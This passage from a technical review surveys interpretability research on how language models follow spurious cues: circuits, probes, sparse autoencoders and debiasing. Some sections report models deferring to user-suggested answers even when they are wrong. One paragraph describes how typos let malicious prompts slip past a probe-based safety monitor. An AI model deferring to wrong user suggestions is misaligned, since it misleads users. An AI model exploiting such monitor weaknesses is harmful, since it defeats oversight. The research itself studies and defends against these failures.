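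These heads formed before the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Most base models already followed the cues in plain text, and copying the base model's query and output weights for the heads into its assistant version hardly changed how often that version followed them. Later training did change how strongly the cues acted. In Tulu-3-8B, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B, a final stage of reinforcement learning made suggested answers more influential. When Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the models from before and after that stage, in layers 10 to 15 only, each model moved most of the way to the other's level of reliance on suggested answers. In the patching experiments on user opinions, an opinion began to reach the last token at around layer 12 of Llama, within the same range.

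The shared heads do not fully account for bad answers. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads. When models wrote free-form answers, patching the heads recovered only 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1% in Llama, where patching random heads recovered almost as many. The circuit may therefore be compact partly because the task lets a model answer by copying a single letter.

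### The price of ignoring a cue

A component carries a cue whether the cue is right or wrong. Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2B's attention to the sentence "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its normal weight. This removed 75% of the wrong answers that the sentence had added when X was wrong, and 76% of the accuracy it had added when X was right. Switching off the label heads would presumably also remove correct answers along with wrong ones wherever an actor's name usually goes with the right label.

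Training against the cue has the same problem. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four methods that train a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. All four reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. In the retrained models, patching the same circuit heads still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, compared with at most 12% for random heads. The models had become less responsive to the cue, but the route from cue to answer remained. For two of the methods, most of the change was in layers before the circuit, so a search for the shortcut's label heads would not identify the layers that training changed most.

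### When the MLPs matter more

Attention heads are suited to cues at a definite place in the text, but a preference that exists before the model reads any text may not need them. GPT-2 models, for example, often choose option A in multiple-choice questions regardless of content. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) used the logit lens to find which components raise the score of "A", and identified late MLPs and some attention heads. The strongest MLP was in layer 9 (counting from 0) in GPT-2 Small and in layer 34 in GPT-2 Large, which wrongly chose "A" on at least 97% of test questions in every dataset. One of the fixed vectors that make up the layer 34 MLP's output favours tokens such as "A" and "An", and it appeared as a source of the bias in all five datasets. The last one or two layers of each model favoured the right answer, but not strongly enough to overcome the bias.

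Li and Gao improved accuracy by editing such vectors, but the gain is hard to interpret because they left out every test question whose right answer was "A". In their two-option dataset, the right answer was therefore always "B", so a model that could never output "A" would score 100% without understanding anything. The edits show that the vectors contribute to the preference, but not that the models became better at answering questions.

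Memorised answers provide stronger evidence for the role of MLPs. Some Qwen models improve on mathematics benchmarks even when reinforcement learning rewards them for random or wrong answers, apparently because the training brings out solutions they saw in pretraining. The cue is the familiar wording of a test question. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) took activations from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained in this way and patched them into the original model. Patching MLPs recovered far more of the improved accuracy than patching attention heads did. Patching produced no comparable recovery in Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no sign of having memorised the benchmarks.

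Yan and colleagues place the decisive step in layers 18 to 20, but their evidence for those layers is weaker than their evidence for MLPs in general. Recovery was high from the early layers onwards and fell abruptly at layer 21, so layers 18 to 20 are the end of a long plateau rather than a peak. They chose these layers partly because other measurements began to change there. They also scaled selected MLP units in the circuit up and down, which raised and lowered performance on the contaminated benchmarks. This is more direct evidence that the units play a causal role.

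The MLP and attention results are compatible. In the actor study, MLPs supplied the association between a name and a label, and attention heads passed it on. A suggested answer already names the option, so the model needs little from memory and can rely mostly on attention. A memorised solution has to come from the model's weights, and in that case the MLPs contribute most.

### Cues without a place in the text

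An actor's name occupies one or two positions that a head can attend to, but many cues have no such location. Zhou and colleagues, who planted "honestly" in business reviews, also planted cues based on categories and writing style. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on a dataset of short texts labelled with one of four emotions, when the cue followed the training pattern and when they reversed it.

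| Planted cue | Same pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 91.4 | 20.3 |
| One of 15 phrases like "honestly" | 91.0 | 50.2 |
| A country or a city | 91.5 | 33.7 |
| Formal or casual language | 89.1 | 30.2 |
| The style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 73.7 | 18.7 |

Style misleads BERT about as badly as a place name does. The countries and cities in the test texts had not appeared in training, so BERT must have learned the category rather than a list of names. The mechanism in the actor study could plausibly detect a category, if an early MLP marks a word as a country and a later head reads the mark. But a formal style has no single position for a head to read, so HTA would presumably spread its score over many words. Zhou and colleagues measured only behaviour, so it remains unknown where their models processed these cues.

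Word overlap is even harder to trace because it is a relation between two sentences. It is a prominent cue, but there seems to be no patching study of it in a large language model. Suitable input pairs are easy to make. McCoy and colleagues mention an earlier test that added "and true is true" to the end of a hypothesis, which lowers its overlap with the premise without changing the correct label. Path patching between the plain and extended versions could show which heads respond to the loss of overlap. The extra words might also affect the model for reasons unrelated to overlap, so the experiment would need a control with an equally long addition made of words from the premise.

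## Probes, and whether a layer uses what it encodes

Word overlap is hard to trace with patching, but a probe for it needs only labelled examples. In 2021, researchers probed versions of BERT trained to rely less on word overlap. Overlap was usually easier to decode from these models than from ordinary BERT, even though they relied on it less. Locating a shortcut therefore takes an intervention as well as a probe. A 2026 study of physics problems tried both on the same models. The intervention worked in only one model, and at a different layer from the one where the probe worked best.

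### Training a probe at each layer

To probe for word overlap, a researcher runs the model on many sentence pairs and saves the residual stream after each layer. In half of the pairs, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The model itself stays unchanged. For each layer ℓ, the researcher then fits a separate linear classifier,

P(overlap) = σ(w_ℓ · h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the saved vector and σ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts w_ℓ and b_ℓ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Accuracy on new pairs gives one point per layer, and it is tempting to read the resulting curve as a map of where the model processes overlap.

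High probe accuracy shows that the vector contains information about overlap, but later layers have their own weights and may not use the direction w_ℓ. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the words overlap and 0 if they don't, and all later layers read only the second. A probe would score 100%, but changing the first number would not affect any answer.

The curve also doesn't reliably show which layer produced the information. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so what layer 3 writes remains readable after layers 4, 5 and 6 unless one of them cancels it. A probe can therefore succeed at layer 6 even if layers 4 to 6 do nothing with overlap.

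### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. If a vector identifies each word, a flexible probe can memorise the right label for every word, whether or not the model represents the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that has become standard. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help with these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

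selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model that uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer. The table gives percentages, with layers numbered from 1.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
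| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe with a hidden layer learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but clearly lower selectivity (accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on random ones), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from layer 1.

The control has its own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that because the control gives a word like "love" the same random tag whether it is a noun or a verb, the probe's best strategy is just to memorise each word's tag, which isn't true of real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the model had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe.

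Random labels also cannot reveal a flaw in the real ones. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B. At layer 32 of 40, accuracy was 100%, but it fell to chance once they adjusted for the source of each question, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so the probe could have taken a shortcut by recognising the benchmark. For the same reason, adjusting for the source also removes the label. These data therefore cannot separate reasoning from format, and the experiment leaves open whether the model represents the kinds of reasoning.

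### Information that a model does not use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models still encode a property that is useless for their task. They trained older, non-transformer sentence encoders on MNLI pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help these models choose a label, yet a probe recovered it from one of them with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. In a similar comparison on the full training set, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when the embeddings started from random values. A transformer could likewise encode a cue because the cue helped it predict words in pretraining, even if its later task does not require that cue.

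A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in BERT with a repeated procedure:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label.

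They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows percentages for four properties, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
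|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing that information did no damage. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal (rank correlation of about 0.09).

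This method removes only what a linear probe can read, so a later layer might recover the property from information encoded non-linearly. It can also remove other information that correlates with the property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes a trade-off between removing the property completely and leaving other information intact.

Newer models show the same gap between encoding and use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's layer-20 activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features. Removing features important to both the probe and the model's choice between "True" and "False" changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features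 important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

Removing even the effective features did not make the answers more accurate. On 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Like the ablation gains in PragWorld, this could reflect a shift towards one answer.

A model can also fail to use information that would have helped it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had to report one of several competing values and gave the wrong one. In one setting, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

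### Debiased models that encode more of the bias

Debiasing methods train a model to rely less on a known cue, and several have improved BERT's results on HANS. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used probes to test whether the cues behind the shortcuts in HANS had also disappeared from BERT's vectors.

The methods first train a weak model that relies mostly on the cue, then use its predictions to train the main model. In one method, debiased focal loss, each training example has the weight

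(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the right label. With γ = 2, an example on which the weak model is 90% confident of the right label has a weight of 0.01. An example on which it gives the right label only 20% has a weight of 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the cue does not solve.

Mendelson and Belinkov then trained linear probes on the vector that BERT's classifier takes as input. Each probe predicted whether all hypothesis words occurred in the premise, whether the hypothesis was an unbroken run of the premise's words, or whether it contained a negative word such as "never". For each probe, half of the examples had the property.

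Besides accuracy, they measured how easily the probe learned, using a method from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose a sender has to transmit 10,000 yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the vectors. Sending the labels directly takes 10,000 bits. Using a probe trained on the earlier labels to predict each new batch might reduce the total to 2,500 bits, a compression of 4. Higher compression means the property is easier to extract.

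The table gives their results for MNLI. The HANS columns show accuracy on pairs where the overlap or subsequence rule gives the wrong answer. The last row shows the debiased model with the highest compression on both properties.

| Version of BERT | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS (%) | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
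| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both cues easier to extract, and debiasing made them easier still. All eight debiased models did better on these HANS pairs than the ordinarily fine-tuned model and had higher compression. Raising γ in the focal-loss method, which strengthens the debiasing, also raised compression. The effect seems fairly specific to the cues, because nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, became only slightly easier to extract on average.

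The evidence that better debiasing goes with more extractable bias is weaker. The correlation was positive in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, but it was −0.26 for negative words on MNLI. Each figure comes from six to eight models, so none would be statistically significant by itself. On SNLI, another inference dataset, two of the debiased models followed overlap less than the ordinary model did and also had lower compression.

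Debiasing might make word overlap easier for a probe to detect because the model has to recognise the sentence pairs on which the simple rule may fail. A model that checks who did what to whom whenever the words overlap must first detect the overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov note that more extractable bias is not necessarily a bad sign.

However, a model can become less reliant on a cue without the cue becoming easier to extract. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, found the same rise in extractability for three existing debiasing methods, but a fall for their own method, which draws together the vectors of examples that share a label but differ in the cue. Their method reduced compression for overlap on MNLI from 3.29 to 2.79 and still beat the other methods on out-of-distribution tests such as HANS.

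Extractability may still help compare debiased models. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, applied the same kind of measure to gender bias and found that it could expose superficial debiasing, where a model's behaviour improves but its representation does not. None of this identifies a layer, because Mendelson and Belinkov probed only the final vector.

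### Physics problems with an irrelevant detail

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, combined probing with an intervention. They built a benchmark, DECOY, with 155 families of four prompts each, in which the right answer provably does not depend on the cue. In one family, a prompt asks for the kinetic energy of a 2.0 kg object moving at 6.0 m/s and mentions that the laboratory floor has an area of 10 m². The other three prompts change the area to 20, 40 and 80 m², but the answer is always ½ × 2.0 × 6.0² = 36 J. For irrelevant quantities like this one, a computer algebra program solves the governing equation and checks that the quantity does not appear in the solution.

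Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer to all four prompts, but the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the first prompt and the last. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so the probability fell to about 36% of its original value. The sensitivity score for a family is the largest such drop,

S = max_j [log P(y* | x₀) − log P(y* | x_j)]

where y* is the right answer, x₀ is the first prompt and x_j is one of the other three. A model that ignored the detail would score 0. Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if S is at least 0.5 nats, which means that at least one change divides the probability by 1.65 or more. They fixed this threshold before training any probe.

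Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 families (50.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32 (22.9%). Qwen was also sensitive on 25 of Llama's 32 families, compared with an expected 16 if the two models' results were unrelated. Some of the sensitivity therefore seems to come from the problems themselves. The rate in Qwen also depended on the kind of detail.

| Detail that changes | Example | Families | Sensitive |
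|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant quantity | The floor area in an energy problem | 35 | 34.3% |
| A quantity in the same units as the answer | The torque of a separate system in a torque problem | 100 | 53.0% |
| The units of a relevant quantity | 200 W rewritten as 0.2 kW | 5 | 100% |

The last kind is not an ordinary irrelevant detail, because a model asked for a power in watts has to convert 0.2 kW but can repeat 200 W. Lower confidence after the change therefore does not necessarily involve a shortcut. The middle kind comes closest to testing for a shortcut, because a model might favour any number with the right units.

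The largest drops came when the distractor nearly matched the answer. In one problem, the answer is 6.928 N·m, and changing the torque of the unrelated system from 3.5 to 6.9 N·m produced a drop of 10.03 nats. However, Qwen got all four versions of this problem wrong. Even on the first prompt, the right answer had a log-probability of −45.5, a probability of practically zero, so the drop measures a change in an answer the model was never likely to give. Near matches are also the exception, and across 100 families with same-unit distractors, closeness to the answer had little linear correlation with the drop (0.07).

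Simple copying does not obviously explain these drops. In another problem, where the answer was 18 N, confidence fell by 2.30 nats when an irrelevant wall temperature was 18 °C. Copying that number should have made the right answer more likely.

### Predicting sensitivity from the residual stream

Mishra and colleagues then trained a probe to predict whether a family was sensitive, using Qwen's residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Unlike a cue probe's label, this probe's label describes the model's behaviour. They averaged the vectors from each family's four prompts. They then trained the probe on 134 of the 135 usable families, scored the one left out, and repeated this until each family had been left out once.

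The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sensitive family scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Of Qwen's 28 layers, layer 18 gave the best probe, at 0.760 (layer 0 is the embeddings). A simpler classifier that used only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, scored 0.727. The difference was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so 135 families are too few to show that the probe is better. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because the researchers chose its best layer afterwards and did not correct for the choice.

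Some of the sensitivity probe's signal reflects how hard a problem is. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly scored 0.766 at predicting sensitivity. Mishra and colleagues still obtained 0.738 after removing the part of the sensitivity probe's score that correctness could explain, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation.

A check similar to a control task is less reassuring. With whole areas of physics held out, such as thermodynamics, the probe scored 0.750 on the real labels and an average of 0.734 on shuffled ones. Shuffled labels would normally give about 0.5, and the paper does not explain the higher figure. The result therefore does not give good evidence that the probe works in a new area. In the main test, 71% of the held-out families closely resembled a family in the training data, so the probe may partly be recognising types of problem.

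Combining different kinds of problems can also inflate a probe's score. On 15 families written after training, a layer-16 probe scored 0.820 overall, but only 0.667 on the same-unit distractors and 0.688 on the unit changes. The overall score was higher because the probe gave high scores to the unit changes as a group, and most of those happened to be sensitive.

Probes can respond to details that the model ignores, whereas DECOY looks for details that the model should ignore but doesn't. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied a probe that detects malicious prompts from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B in *Latent Undertow*. Adding about three ordinary typing errors to each message lowered the probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. A typo rotated the internal vector at its position by 43° to 56° on average, but most of the effect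 disappeared within about ten tokens. Reading the probe after a short fixed text added to the end of the message reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6. A probe's result can thus depend on the token position as well as the layer.

### Switching off heads in layer 16

To find out what causes the sensitivity, Mishra and colleagues ablated attention heads in Qwen and measured S again. They used 20 strongly sensitive families with same-unit distractors. Their measure is the normalised recovery,

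R = (S_before − S_after) / S_before

which is 0 if the ablation has no effect and 1 if it removes the drop exactly. Ablating heads 11, 13, 24 and 26 of layer 16 gave an average recovery of 1.870 (95% interval 1.560 to 2.198). Nearly all of this came from head 11, which gave 1.848 when ablated alone. No combination of the other three exceeded 0.24.

A recovery above 1 means the ablation reversed the effect. If S was 2.0 nats before, a recovery of 1.87 leaves it at −1.74. The right answer is at least 1.74 nats more likely with every other value of the detail than with the first. A model that ignored the detail would have a recovery of exactly 1, so this ablated model still depends on it, on average almost as strongly as before but in the opposite direction. S counts only drops, so it does not register this dependence as sensitivity. Mishra and colleagues also capped each family's recovery at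 1, which gave an average of 0.969. The original drop therefore disappeared in nearly every family, but the cap hides the reversal.

They ran several controls on the same 20 families.

| Intervention | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Ablating the four heads in layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Inserting activations from a family with a distractor but no sensitivity | 0.590 |
| Inserting activations from a family with the same answer | 0.405 |
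| Ablating heads in layer 10 instead | 0.374 |
| Random changes of the same size in layer 16 | 0.021 |
| Inserting activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 |

In all 20 families, the ablation had a larger effect than the random changes, so general disruption does not explain the effect. Accuracy on 40 other families was 70.0% before the ablation and 71.3% after, which is also evidence against broad damage. Activations from an insensitive family produced about a third of head 11's recovery, and Mishra and colleagues attribute the other two-thirds specifically to sensitivity.

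They also describe the effect as one layer wide, because head 11 gave a recovery of only 0.540 in layer 15 and −0.049 in layer 17. But heads with the same number in different layers are separate units with separate weights, so the comparison shows only that two other heads matter less, not where a single mechanism begins and ends.

The heads mattered for some families outside the original 20. Recovery was above 0.5 in all five problems with an irrelevant quantity, but below 0.35 in four of the five with changed units, which supports treating unit changes as a different phenomenon.

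It is still unclear what head 11 does, unlike the label heads in the actor study, which turn a name into a verdict. It might suppress copying, as head 7 of layer 10 does in GPT-2 Small. If so, it would lower the score of an answer that resembles a number in the prompt, and removing it would let that number raise the score instead, producing a recovery above 1. The paper does not test this explanation. Recovery was unrelated to how close the distractor was to the answer (a correlation of −0.04), which counts against it.

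### Where a probe works best

Mishra and colleagues found no reliable effect when they tried the same approach in two other models. In Llama, ablating several heads in layer 21 gave an average recovery of 1.748, but the 95% interval ran from −3.461 to 6.653. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, ablating heads in layer 44 gave a recovery of only 0.086. Later exploratory runs pointed to a more promising head in layer 21 of Llama, but the researchers do not rely on those runs because the records are incomplete. Neither result rules out a similar mechanism elsewhere in these models.

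In DeepSeek, a sensitivity probe worked best at layer 44, with an AUROC of 0.703, but intervening at that layer was not effective. In Llama, the probe worked best at layer 0, the embeddings, before any attention head or MLP had run. In Qwen, it worked best two layers after the heads that mattered.

Interventions at the position the probe reads had little effect even in Qwen. Replacing the entire residual vector at the last prompt token gave a recovery of 0.108. When Mishra and colleagues added the probe's direction to the vectors of 30 stable families, only 37% became sensitive at twice the probe's normal scale. The direction influences the answer somewhat, but most of the effect must depend on something else.

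Middle layers are often good places to read information of any kind. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering. The best layer was often near the middle, and it beat the last layer by 2% to 16% on average. A peak in a probe's accuracy at the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers do anything special with a particular cue.

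Researchers who have compared probing and removal layer by layer have often found that a probe's accuracy at a layer doesn't match the effect of removing the information there. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12 (counting from 1), but a probe could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. With the word visible, a probe scored above 80% at every layer, but removal did the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered prediction accuracy by 41 points.

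*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a wider gap in a model that had to infer how much its conversation partner knew. A probe read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the model's behaviour. The same change began to work only near layer 36. This delay did not occur when the conversation stated the attribute outright. The study covers one model and 28 base conversations, and proposes that the gap grows with how much a model has to infer. If so, the gap should be wider for word overlap, which a model has to work out by comparing two sentences, than for an actor's name, which appears in the text.

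## Finding shortcuts in features spread over several layers

If a probe can read a cue in a layer, that layer usually also holds information the model needs, so switching the layer off removes both. If the cue enters through several layers, removing any one of them may not change the answer. In the invented example below, a classifier reads the biography of a male nurse and chooses between "nurse" (positive numbers) and "professor" (negative numbers).

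| | From gender | From profession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | −1.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Layer 3 | −0.8 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Both layers | −1.8 | +1.5 | −0.3 |

The classifier wrongly answers "professor". Without layer 2 the total is −0.1, and without layer 3 it is −0.2, so the answer stays wrong. Removing both layers leaves the classifier with no information. Removing only the gender column raises the total to +1.5 and gives the right answer. Doing this in a real model requires a way to split each layer's activity into parts that correspond to separate concepts.

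### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Tiwari and colleagues used on Gemma-2-9B, does this by learning to rewrite a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, and the number fᵢ, its activation, measures how strongly that direction is present. Together they make up one feature. The constant vector b is the same for every input, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. An encoder computes the activations as f = ReLU(Wx + c), where W and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

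L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

where x̂ is the sum without ε. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, the sparsity term, penalises active features. A larger λ makes fewer features active at a time but usually worsens the reconstruction.

Unlike a probe, the autoencoder needs no labels. A person works out afterwards what a feature represents, mainly by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. This could reveal a cue that nobody had thought to look for.

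### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a shortcut. They worked with Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers numbered from 0, and trained separate autoencoders on its embeddings and on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. They then trained a linear classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses' biographies, using the residual stream after layer 4, averaged over all the tokens in each biography.

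Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse was female, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training data would change if a feature's activation were zero. To avoid a separate run for every feature, Marks and colleagues multiplied the change in activation by the average slope of the loss between the two values.
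2. Inspect the features with the largest effects. There were 67, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession.
3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

One feature in the attention output of layer 3 responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". The researchers removed it but kept a feature in the residual stream of layer 2 that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

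The table gives percentages on the test data. Gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% means no overall reliance on gender. The last two columns follow from the first two because the four groups are equal in size.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy where gender fits | Profession accuracy where gender misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
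| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Keyword similarities only | 83.3 | 60.1 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The keyword classifier used only each biography's similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure". For the neuron comparison, the researchers removed 55 entries of the model's activation vectors instead of features. They chose these entries by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced data, an advantage that SHIFT did not have. This still removed much less of the bias than SHIFT did.

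SHIFT raised accuracy by 60 points on biographies where gender suggests the wrong profession and lowered it by about 7 where gender suggests the right one. This pattern is expected from removing a shortcut, and a constant preference for one profession could not produce it. On biographies like those in the training data, where gender always suggests the right profession, the 55 features together would therefore count as useful.

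However, only the linear classifier on top of the language model learned to treat gender as evidence of profession. Pythia-70M's weights stayed fixed, so the features show how information about gender reached the classifier and do not locate a shortcut that the language model learned.

### A cue already present in the embeddings

Ten of the 55 features came from the embeddings, before any layer had run. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that removing only these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst of the four groups, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% when all 55 were removed. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall but 58.5% for the worst group. Researchers could thus block much of the cue at more than one point, but blocking it at the embeddings was the most effective.

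This suggests that the classifier relied mostly on individual gendered words, so a simpler method might work as well. The post tested this by deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training a new classifier on them. The new classifier scored 93.7% when reading from layer 1, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining, but only 86.5% when reading from layer 4, perhaps because later layers encode gender inferred from names and other words that remained.

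The post concludes that the biographies are too easy a test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. SHIFT has the advantage that inspecting features can reveal the cue, whereas deleting words requires knowing it in advance. But SHIFT may have succeeded here only because it had much the same effect as deleting words. If so, it might not work for a cue such as word overlap, which is not contained in any single word.

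### An automatic removal test

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test called Spurious Correlation Removal. It again starts with a linear classifier trained on data in which the cue and the label coincide. A second probe, trained to predict the cue, replaces the human judge. The test sets to zero the features that contribute most to that probe, then measures the first classifier's accuracy on balanced data. The score is

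S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

where A_biased and A_ablated are the classifier's accuracies before and after the removal, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the removal closed the whole gap. By this formula, the original SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

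Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, mainly on layer 12 (counting from 0) of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model. The cue was gender for four pairs of professions and review sentiment for four pairs of Amazon product categories. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together, scored best. With most other designs, larger dictionaries scored worse, possibly because they split gender into many narrow features, so that removing 20 of them leaves more of the cue behind.

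Typical scores are well below 0.86. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested a published autoencoder for the same layer and found an average score of 0.174 after removing 10 features and 0.351 after removing 500. The comparison with SHIFT is rough because the model and tasks differ and SHIFT removed features from several layers. Still, most of the gap remained even after Chanin removed 500 features.

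Chanin also found the score unreliable. On artificial data with known features, an autoencoder that represented them perfectly scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones when the test removed 10 features. The rank correlation between the score and an autoencoder's true quality was +0.65 with 10 features removed but −0.64 with 500. On real data, two of four autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained, even with only 10 features removed. Chanin recommends against using the score to compare autoencoders, which casts doubt on the ranking of designs in *SAEBench*. This does not undermine the original SHIFT result, which rests on measured accuracies. Three months later, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still used the score, describing it as a test of whether an autoencoder can remove a shortcut and leave the real task intact.

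### Sparse features and plain probes

If features separate a cue from the real signal, classifiers built on them should stay more accurate when the data change. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this as part of a comparison on 113 datasets, mainly using layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They trained some probes on the features that differed most between the two classes and others directly on the model's activations. The feature-based probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. On eight datasets with altered test data, such as translated text, they often did worse than a plain linear probe.

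Reliance on spurious features explained little of the drop in AUROC on altered data. Kantamneni and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to rank eight features by relevance and kept only the top-ranked one. In two of the three datasets they tried, this raised AUROC on the altered data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than it had dropped. In one of the two, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". The top-ranked feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, which shows that a feature can look relevant to the task but be too narrow.

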